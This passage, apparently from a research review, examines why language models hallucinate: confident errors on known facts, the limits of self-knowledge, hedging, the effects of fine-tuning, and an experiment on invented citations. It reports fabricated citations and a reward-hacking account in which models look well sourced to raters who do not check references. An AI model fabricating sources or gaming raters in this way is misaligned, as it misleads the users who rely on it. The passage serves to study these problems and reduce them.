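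Confident errors are rare in these tests, but they don't look random. The researchers compared the confident errors that a model made under different kinds of ordinary request. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the overlap was 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random selections of its errors. An earlier paper from the same group, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found confident errors across models and datasets, and found that existing correction methods handled them poorly.

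The main weakness of the *HACK* experiment is that the researchers provoked errors on facts the models knew, and the errors users meet in practice may have other causes. The models were also small. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about larger ones. Hu, Tong and colleagues gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models a paragraph that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% over 2,925 questions. Many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

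Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations from pretraining. For example, given a paragraph stating that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, a model might still choose Einstein because the theory and his name so often occur together. Their test shows that a model can have a fact and fail to use it, but it doesn't measure how sure the models were. The test also requires comparing two people, which is harder than recalling a birthday.

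### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues' rewording test measures knowledge more generously. After a wrong answer, they tried up to 30 paraphrases of the question, with several instructions and levels of randomness. An error is recoverable (a "semantic illusion" in their terms) if any version produces the right answer, and persistent (a "confabulation") if every version produces a confident wrong one. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the result as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination.

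They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Some methods compare several answers to the same question, some read the model's internal states, and others supply outside knowledge. They gave each method only the original question, so it could not benefit from the rewordings.

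The table shows how errors were classified with and without one extra instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. It also shows the average performance of the seven methods that rely on uncertainty. The correction rate is the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, ordinary instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
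| Share of errors, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, ordinary instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, ordinary instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods corrected more than seven times as many recoverable errors as persistent ones. Only methods that supply outside knowledge did much for persistent errors, and even they corrected only about 20%, perhaps because the material they supplied often lacked the missing fact. The gap also appeared in methods that don't use rewording, so it isn't only a result of defining persistent errors as those that survive every rewording.

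Under ordinary instructions, the detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to replies classed as expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to persistent errors and 0.43 to recoverable ones. A detector can therefore appear to work well by flagging answers that already express uncertainty. Once the model could say "I don't know", the detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states were best at catching persistent errors, so activations can sometimes contain a warning even when the answer is confident.

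Inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4%. This supports the incentive explanation less strongly than it seems to, because an error stops counting as persistent if the model admits doubt in just one of its many attempts. For example, a false date given 40 times would not count as persistent if the model also said "I don't know" once. The drop shows that few errors persist through every attempt when the model is invited to express doubt, but it doesn't show that a user asking once would see any doubt.

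The generous test also explains why Kim and colleagues find knowledge behind nearly two-thirds of errors, while *HACK* estimates 4–10%. In *HACK*, a model must answer correctly all six times to count as knowing a fact. In Kim and colleagues' test, one right answer is enough, and for the median recoverable error, the model answered correctly on only 13–17% of the rewordings. Some of those successes could be luck, because a model choosing at random among ten plausible answers would be right at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. The question sets also differ, and Kim and colleagues selected theirs to study the categories, so their percentages don't describe ordinary use. The share of errors that occur "despite knowledge" therefore depends heavily on how reliably a model must produce a fact to count as knowing it.

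### Knowing more without knowing the limits

Yona and colleagues focus more on whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong than on whether it could have produced the right one. They argue that models have become more factual mostly by storing more facts, and that models may be too poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones to get much better at recognizing their own errors.

Their main evidence is that published AUROC values mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One study of semantic entropy found an average of 0.79 across 30 pairings of models and tasks. In another, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies, which often involve obscure facts. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the values may understate what newer models can do.

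They also plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, comparing accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the questions each model attempts. A model that never abstains has the same score on both and lies on the diagonal, where most leading models are found. More cautious models do better on the questions they attempt but have lower overall accuracy. No model comes near the corner where both scores are high.

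Two other findings fit the argument. Long reasoning before an answer often increases hallucinations and makes models abstain less, which Yona and colleagues attribute to training that rewards finishing the task. OpenAI researchers also trained a model to confess its own misbehavior, but in their reading, the training did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally.

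### What fewer errors cost in right answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong, but its developer will accept at most 50 wrong answers, or 5% of all questions. The model must abstain on at least 200 of the questions it would get wrong, and it can identify them only by its confidence. Because it also has low confidence in some right answers, it will withhold those too.

Yona and colleagues simulated this choice with 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution that leans high and scores for wrong answers from one that leans low. The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then rescaled the scores to make calibration almost perfect, so any remaining shortfall in performance comes from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

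In the simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. On 1,000 questions, the model would lose 390 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. It would still give 410 answers, and 50 of them, or about 12%, would be wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all 1,000 questions. The share of right answers lost falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and is below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. No method that the researchers know of comes close to 0.95 on tasks that depend on stored facts.

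This loss of correct answers explains why a company might accept hallucinations even if it cared about preventing them. Few users would choose an assistant that declined 590 questions out of 1,000 when it could have answered 390 of those correctly. The incentive and self-knowledge explanations are connected here, because a model that can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many right answers to avoid errors, and accuracy-based tests then penalize the developer for withholding them.

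### How firm the limit is

The 52% figure depends on the simulation's assumptions as well as on the AUROC. Another model with 750 right and 250 wrong answers could give a single high confidence to 62% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and a single low confidence to the rest. Its AUROC would also be 0.71. If it abstained whenever its confidence was low, it would make 50 errors, as required, but lose only 38% of its right answers. This is the best any calibrated model with that AUROC can do.

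The shape matters even more for better models. At an AUROC of 0.85, such a two-level signal could meet the same target while losing 10% of right answers, compared with 28% in the simulation. Losing 10% might be acceptable in medicine or law. The trade-off therefore exists across the range that Yona and colleagues report, but its size at the upper end is uncertain by almost a factor of three. They advise researchers to publish the full curve of errors against lost answers, because a single AUROC can hide how many right answers are lost at the point where a developer wants to operate.

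The empty corner in their plot is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that answered the half of the questions it knew and abstained on the rest would have perfect self-knowledge, but its overall accuracy would be 50%, far from the corner. On a test of obscure facts, the corner could be empty simply because the models don't know enough of the answers. The lower accuracy of cautious models is also inconclusive, since those models may simply know less.

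Comparing one model with itself is more informative. GPT-5-mini made about 73% fewer errors on the plain SimpleQA questions than when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, but it also gave about 27% fewer right answers. A two-level signal that separated right answers from errors this well would have an AUROC of about 0.73, which is within the published range. This is one real model on one difficult test, but it suggests that the trade-off isn't just a product of the simulation.

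The claim about where past gains came from has less support. A direct test would follow several generations of models and measure how many facts each one knew and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC values come from different models, tasks and methods, and the plot compares models at a single time. This evidence is consistent with discrimination having stayed the same, but doesn't establish it.

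Yona and colleagues also cite confident hallucinations, including those in *HACK*, as evidence that a model's internal states often lack the information needed to spot an error. The *HACK* results only partly support this. The errors it calls confident concern facts the model could state correctly, so by definition the model had the relevant knowledge. When Simhi and colleagues compared methods for catching these errors, prompts that asked the model to reflect did worst, and abstaining on low certainty did next worst. Probes trained on activations did better, with results only slightly below those on other errors. Adding more of these errors to the probes' training examples improved the results by a few points. The activations evidently contain signs of some confident errors that the model's certainty doesn't reveal.

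The conjecture describes existing models and ways of reading them. It is unproven, unlike the result that calibrated base models must make errors. Yona and colleagues argue that closing the gap with better probes would require a universal representation of truth covering every obscure fact, which they doubt exists.

That reply sets a higher standard than a developer needs to meet. A probe that works only for biographical questions would still reduce false birthdays, and Orgad and colleagues found probes that worked well within one kind of task but not across tasks. However, many separate detectors would be laborious to build and maintain, and none of the results suggests that they could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on obscure facts. The conjecture is plausible for the near future but much less convincing as a permanent limit.

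### Wording that matches the model's own doubt

Because discrimination is hard to improve, Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, faithful uncertainty, in which a model words each answer to match its confidence in that answer. The model would state high-confidence answers plainly and present the others as guesses, instead of having to either assert an answer or withhold it.

They measure the model's own confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

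confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the original answer

Another language model then judges how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, going only by its wording. The two numbers give a score:

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how sure the wording sounds and the model's confidence

Suppose a model says that someone's birthday is 3 July, and four of its ten repeated answers give another date. Its confidence is 0.6. If "Her birthday is 3 July" sounds 95% certain to a reader, that differs from the model's confidence by 0.35, so the score is 0.65. If "I think it's 3 July, but I'm not certain" sounds 60% certain, the score is 1. When the researchers average this score evenly over all levels of confidence, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5. Current leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, so a reader can learn little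 from their wording about how stable their answers are.

Faithfulness is easier for a model to achieve than accuracy because its output only has to match its own tendencies, which its weights already determine. Accuracy requires the output to match the world, including facts the model never saw. If a model is asked for a person's birthday, for example, a developer can measure its faithfulness without knowing the correct date, even if nobody has ever checked it.

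A model's weights determine how much its answers to a question would vary, but that doesn't necessarily make the variation easy for the model to use while it is writing. Asking the question ten times shows the spread, but a model writing one reply has to estimate it from its activations. This is partly possible. Ji and colleagues used probes that read the activations before the answer and got just over half the benefit of repeated sampling.

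The table shows the proposal applied to the earlier model with 1,000 questions, with the same simulated confidences and a hedge on every answer where the cautious model would abstain.

| Policy | Plain and right | Plain and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain when unsure | 360 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 590 |
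| Hedge when unsure | 360 | 50 | 390 | 200 | 0 |

Hedging keeps the 390 right answers that abstaining would lose, but it leaves the 50 plain errors in place. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will remove them. Mistral 7B Instruct named Caerleon in 29 of 30 answers, so its confidence by this measure was about 0.97. A plain statement that the World Heritage Site is in Caerleon would score almost perfectly for faithfulness, although the right town is Blaenavon.

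Researchers might detect some of these confident mistakes by measuring confidence over rewordings of the prompt as well as repeats. Repeating a question in the same words shows how much the answer varies by chance, but *HACK* and Kim and colleagues both found answers that changed when the surrounding words changed. A model that always answers "Arctic fox" after one introduction and "polar bear" after another is less certain than it appears from either alone. The broader measurement would count that disagreement as doubt, but it would take more computation and would miss mistakes that persist through every rewording.

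Faithful uncertainty would also matter for models that can search the web. A model can look up a birthday it doesn't know, but it needs some signal that it is uncertain. Without a reliable signal, it will either search for facts it already has or fail to search when it should, and Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents search far more than necessary. The same limit applies as in conversation, because a model with high confidence in a false date has no reason to check it.

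### Whether hedging solves the problem or renames it

Yona and colleagues say that the trade-off between trust and usefulness "dissolves" once hallucination means a confident error instead of any error. Under the new definition, the hedging model in the table hallucinates 50 times instead of 250, but it gives as many wrong answers as before. A benchmark that reported only hallucinations would show an 80% improvement with no change in the model's knowledge or in how well its confidence separates true answers from false ones.

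Counting this way makes sense because only a hedged error gives the reader a reason to check. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 of 24 lead authors of papers on hallucination agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. A fair evaluation should still report all wrong answers, not only the confident ones, because otherwise a developer could get credit for adding "I think" to everything.

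The scoring method catches that trick, since a model that hedged every answer equally would sound too doubtful when it was sure. But about 66% of the 590 hedged answers in the table are right, and the reader can't tell which. Hedging therefore leaves the user, instead of the model, to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. This is useful when the user can check a date in a minute, and less useful when checking takes hours or the user has to act immediately. It may not help at all when software ignores the wording and copies the date into a record.

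A commercial objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers, which may partly explain why training on human preferences produces them. Yona and colleagues respond that they aren't proposing doubt in creative writing, and that a model can flag one line of code or one date without hedging the whole reply. This makes hedging less annoying but doesn't show that users will reward it. If raters still prefer the confident version of a wrong answer, post-training will keep teaching models to sound sure, for the reasons the incentive explanation gives. Training would then need to reward wording that matches the model's confidence, just as it needs to reward abstention.

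They also respond to the worry that work on uncertainty will draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. This risk seems small because developers already have strong commercial reasons to add knowledge. The proposal also depends on developers continuing to do so, since knowledge is its only remedy for confident mistakes.

When a model hedges well, it is hard to tell whether its hedging depends on its internal confidence or only on the presence of rare names. Yona and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and call for experiments that alter a model's internal confidence and check whether its wording changes to match.

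Yona and colleagues also warn that post-training, which worsened GPT-4's calibration, may damage the uncertainty signals of base models. In *HACK*, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a token probability of at least 0.5, while in the post-trained version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A confidence threshold chosen for the base model would therefore let many more errors through after post-training. The post-trained model may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as the base model does, because its confidence on right answers may have risen too.

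Yona and colleagues identify a difficulty with correcting confident errors by training models on examples of honest doubt. The examples are fixed in advance, while the right amount of doubt depends on what the particular model knows at that moment. A model trained to say "I don't know" about a fact it has learned acquires false doubt, and one trained to answer confidently about a fact it lacks learns to assert things without knowing them.

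## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training, a model learns to reproduce example answers, many of them written by people. If those answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, it may learn to assert things it doesn't know. It would then learn to guess before developers compared it with other models on a leaderboard.

### Schulman's hypothesis

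John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, set out this idea on April 19, 2023, in a talk in a public lecture series at Berkeley (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he blamed some hallucinations on behavior cloning, or training a model to copy what people wrote.

His example was *Solo*, a Star Wars film. If a model read about the film in pretraining, an example answer about it teaches the model to report what it knows. If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the same example teaches the model to make up a plausible answer. Conversely, if the person writing the example doesn't know something that the model does, and writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold what it knows. The right example answer therefore depends on what the model knows, which the writer can't see.

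Two years earlier, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) made the related argument that a model imitating better-informed writers in effect picks one of the possible facts at random and then writes as if it had observed it.

This would discourage abstention because of how the training loss is calculated. Fine-tuning usually minimizes the same loss as pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the example answer. Suppose that answer is a birthday the model never learned. If the model assigns 50% to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 730, or about 6.6. If it instead spreads all the probability over the dates, its loss falls to ln 365, or about 5.9. Training therefore pushes the model to stop abstaining, although it has learned nothing about the birthday. If the example answer were "I don't know", training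 would make abstention more likely.

### Losing known facts while learning new ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used one model from Google's PaLM 2 family and short factual questions to be answered from memory. They first asked the base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four categories based on its answers. The model always answered "highly known" facts correctly and never answered "unknown" facts correctly. The two categories in between covered less consistent results.

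They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to give wrong answers to other questions rose linearly with the share of unknown facts in the set. Because the model learns these facts late, a developer can avoid much of the harm by stopping training early. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the questions it still attempted no longer fell as training continued.

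Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the main result in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts outside the training set. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the unknown facts.

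The table compares four ways of training this model.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None given | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Same facts, only attention layers change | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Same facts, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of 94.6% | About 91% |

The third method freezes the layers that do most to store facts, so the model learns the format but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. It then continues training on all the facts, penalizing the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. Yona and colleagues cite this work and that of Gekhman and colleagues as ways to reduce hallucination during training.

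### Why the known facts disappear

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons for the loss. The model might have picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman proposed. It might have run out of room to store facts. Or learning a new fact might have damaged stored facts about similar things.

To separate these explanations, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points, but with codes it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. If limited storage were the cause, the losses should have been similar. A test with 10,000 places added two mixtures of name parts and code parts. Across the four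 kinds of name, the model forgot more when the invented places were more similar to real cities in the base model's activations, with losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a single store in which similar names have similar addresses. For a single training step, the effect on a real place is:

change in the score for "Greece" when asked about Milan = size of the update toward "Greece" × similarity between Bergadena and Milan

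Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes it slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece too. A code does little harm because it has little similarity to Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a compatible result by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

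Kaplan and colleagues argue that a purely behavioral account can't easily explain the gap between names and codes. Their argument holds for the loss of known facts, but it has little bearing on Schulman's hypothesis, which concerns questions the model can't answer. Their tests used facts the model had known and never measured whether it would decline a question, so a habit of guessing could exist alongside the loss of facts. Self-distillation would probably preserve such a habit, because the saved copy had been trained only on questions with answers. Gekhman and colleagues' linear result is ambiguous in the same way, since accuracy can fall because a model has lost facts or because it has become readier to guess.

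Damage to stored facts fits neither the incentive nor the self-knowledge explanation, because the model ends up knowing less. The damage seems smaller in realistic training. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended 2.6 points below the base model's. With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

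### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) more directly tested the habit of guessing. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn the answers to unfamiliar questions but can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer usually follows them. They call that answer a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the particular question. For birthdays the model doesn't know, the blind guess is a date if the fine-tuning examples answer with dates, and "I don't know" if they answer that way.

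Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. In the first copy's training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones the correct option was B half the time and C the other half. Both models favored the correct option on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved toward an even spread over the four options, and the second's moved toward half B and half C.

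The researchers then used TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. They compared three sets of labels, and the second and third contained equal numbers of "I don't know" labels.

| Labels in the training set | Replies as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
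| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" regardless of familiarity, correct answers for the rest | No change in how often the model abstained |

The first two rows support Schulman's hypothesis. The same model guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions depending on how the researchers had labeled other unfamiliar questions. The third row matters more for self-knowledge. Training on many "I don't know" labels taught the model to give that answer often, but the model learned when to give it only if the labels matched what the base model could answer.

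The experiment was limited to one small model, and the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account best fits wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They found the same pattern when they trained with rewards instead of example answers.

It also appeared in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. When every unfamiliar answer in a reward model's training data was correct, it rated other unfamiliar answers as correct too, whether or not they were. Reinforcement learning could therefore reward invented facts that the reward model can't check.

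Kang and colleagues tried to prevent this in two writing tasks, biographies and summaries of film and book plots. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model they were fine-tuning. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. After ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the second reward model gave about as many true facts as the one trained with the first, and far fewer false ones.

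### Training a model to add "I am unsure"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, turned this kind of labeling into a training method. It has four steps:

1. The base model answers every question in the training set once.
2. The researchers compare each reply with the correct answer and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. They write a training example for each question, containing the correct answer and a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
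4. They fine-tune the model on these examples.

The examples still contain the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so the method teaches new facts along with doubt about them. It could still cause the kind of damage that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using MMLU and ParaRel, a set of factual questions. They trained on half the topics in each set and tested on new questions from those topics and on questions from the other half. To measure average precision, they ranked answers by confidence and averaged the share that were correct as the cut-off moved down the list. Average precision rises when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, but also when the model gets more answers right. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with R-Tuning.

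| Test and model size | Trained topics, ordinary | Trained topics, R-Tuning | Other topics, ordinary | Other topics, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 92.9 | 93.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| ParaRel, 7B | 93.3 | 93.6 | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| ParaRel, 13B | 94.0 | 94.4 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, 3B | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 58.2 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| MMLU, 13B | 51.9 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

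On the trained topics, R-Tuning helped in all six cases, but in five of them the gain was less than a point. On other topics, it helped in four cases and hurt in two. All the large gains came from the 13-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to decline to answer a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, and they cite better results on a separate set of questions after training on five datasets together. The table supports their claim for the largest model but offers little support for it in the two smaller ones.

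They also tested a version that replaces the answer with an expression of doubt whenever the base model was wrong. They report how many questions this model attempted, so we can calculate what was lost through its caution. The table gives percentages of all questions for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | Doubt labels: right | Doubt labels: wrong | Doubt labels: declined |
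|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| ParaRel, other topics | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, trained topics | 43.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, other topics | 51.2 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 |

The model's caution carried over to new topics. On ParaRel's other topics, it made 51 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave 19 fewer right answers. But on the trained topics, its right answers fell by slightly more than its errors did. The base model had answered only 42% of these questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 67%. The labels recorded what the base model could do before training, so they probably taught it to decline many questions it could have learned to answer, which is the withholding Schulman warned about.

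The table also implies a rough measure of discrimination, an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.71 for the choice to attempt or decline, if the two versions of the model would otherwise have given the same answers. That is at or below the bottom of the range Yona and colleagues report for confidence signals in general, so these labels didn't give the model unusually good self-knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on questions with no correct answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. The main version of R-Tuning declined 87–99% of these, while the models without it declined at most 35%, even when the prompt allowed them to decline. But Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions in their test sets, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. This is a concern because the smaller models trained with doubt labels answered only 2–13% of MMLU questions.

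A third version sorts the training questions without using the correct answers. The base model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers get "I am unsure". This did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. In all 12, it did better than fine-tuning a model in the ordinary way and then measuring how often its ten answers agreed. A model can therefore learn to state, in one reply, some of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals. Zhang and colleagues think that learning to predict uncertainty may also have changed the model's internal states in ways that improve its answers. Because this version usually answered more accurately too, we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from better self-knowledge.

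### What the labels rely on

These experiments support the incentive explanation in a broad sense. Researchers made the same base model guess or abstain by changing the example answers it was fine-tuned on, with no leaderboard involved. The training loss created the incentive, though the developer may not have meant to reward guessing.

Labels alone can't teach a model when to abstain. An "I don't know" label on a question about one obscure birthday helps the model abstain on another only if its activations already represent the two questions as similar. Ferrando and colleagues' familiarity features, which form in pretraining, are one candidate for that signal. In Kang and colleagues' third training set, the labels did not track any such signal, so the model had no basis for choosing when to abstain.

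A model fine-tuned on labels from its own failures may still mainly learn to recognize hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models raised the same doubt. Fine-tuning one model on labels from another model's failures would test this.

Fixed labels also become outdated as fine-tuning improves a model's answers. Yona and colleagues see this as part of the difficulty of training on examples of honest doubt. Rewards calculated from the model's current answers would avoid part of this problem because they change with the model.

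## An experiment on invented citations

The fine-tuning experiments used labels that researchers had chosen for the purpose. Naboulsi instead tested released models at successive stages of ordinary post-training to find out whether that training teaches them to invent citations. Citations suit this question because a reader can usually check whether a cited work exists.

He hypothesized that invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Raters who never look up references will rate an answer with an invented reference as highly as one with a real reference. Training on their preferences could therefore teach a model to cite something whether or not it knows a source. The competing explanation is that models invent references only because they can't recall real ones. In May 2026, before any model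 had answered a question, he registered his predictions and statistical methods.

### Well-known, obscure and nonexistent sources

The test has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third of the questions ask for a well-known source, such as a paper with at least 1,000 citations. Another third ask for a source that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations. The rest ask for a source that doesn't exist. To make sure these sources didn't exist, Naboulsi searched the main databases and rejected any candidate whose title or meaning was close to that of a real work.

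The test depends on the obscure questions. A model has probably not memorized a rarely cited paper, so it is no more able to name that paper than one that doesn't exist. If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave much the same whether the paper is obscure or nonexistent. Naboulsi expected a model trained to look well sourced to behave differently in the two cases, because the honest answer differs. He predicted that, with post-training, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where he thought models had the strongest incentive to invent a source.

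This prediction separates the two accounts less well than it seems to. A model that can't recall the obscure paper may not be able to tell the two kinds of question apart, and a rater who doesn't check sources would reward an invented citation equally on both. The main statistical comparison is also between obscure questions and well-known ones. Models are more likely to know famous works, so a steeper rise on the obscure questions could come from ignorance as easily as from incentives.

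### From base model to finished assistant

Naboulsi used open-weight models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The first twelve checkpoints came from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion (both built on Llama 3.1), and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four from each family were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimization (which trains a model to favor the better-rated of two answers), and the finished model.

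Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- The plain prompt gives only the question.
- The citation prompt also asks for at least two academic citations.
- The abstention prompt says that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- The long-answer prompt asks for several thorough paragraphs, about as long as the citation prompt calls for, but doesn't mention sources.

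Naboulsi looked up each of the 40,840 citations in the 43,200 answers in publication and court databases. If the lookup didn't confirm a citation, a language model with web search judged whether the work existed. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fabricated, and an answer with no citations counts as honest. In a hand check, 8 of 20 citations that the lookups had confirmed turned out to be fabricated, so Naboulsi had the judge model re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations. He reports every main result with and without this correction.

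On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished ones, or from 4.5% to 49.8% without the correction. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, after which the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of base models. After each of the later stages, they were about 17 times those of base models. Schulman's hypothesis also attributes the problem to supervised fine-tuning, before raters' preferences have any influence.

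Only 5–21% of the base models' answers contained any citation, compared with 76–84% of the finished models' answers, so the low starting point isn't evidence of restraint. Part of the increase comes from models learning to cite anything at all.

The registered prediction failed. On twelve checkpoints, fabrication rose only slightly faster on obscure questions than on well-known ones, and the difference could easily be chance. The test was also too small, because Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but run 12, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had planned for. He then added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5 72B, which raised the chance to 83%. This time, fabrication rose slightly more slowly on the obscure questions. Post-training seems to have changed how the models answer in general, not just how they answer difficult questions.

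### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt, which leaves the model's knowledge fixed. The table shows Naboulsi's corrected estimates of the share of answers that contain a fabricated citation.

| Checkpoints | Plain prompt | Citation prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, set of twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, set of twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
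| Base, set of fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, set of fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations therefore raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models across twelve checkpoints, and by 41.5 points more across fifteen. Without the correction, the differences are 33.5 and 28.9 points. The effect appeared in law, academic research and medicine.

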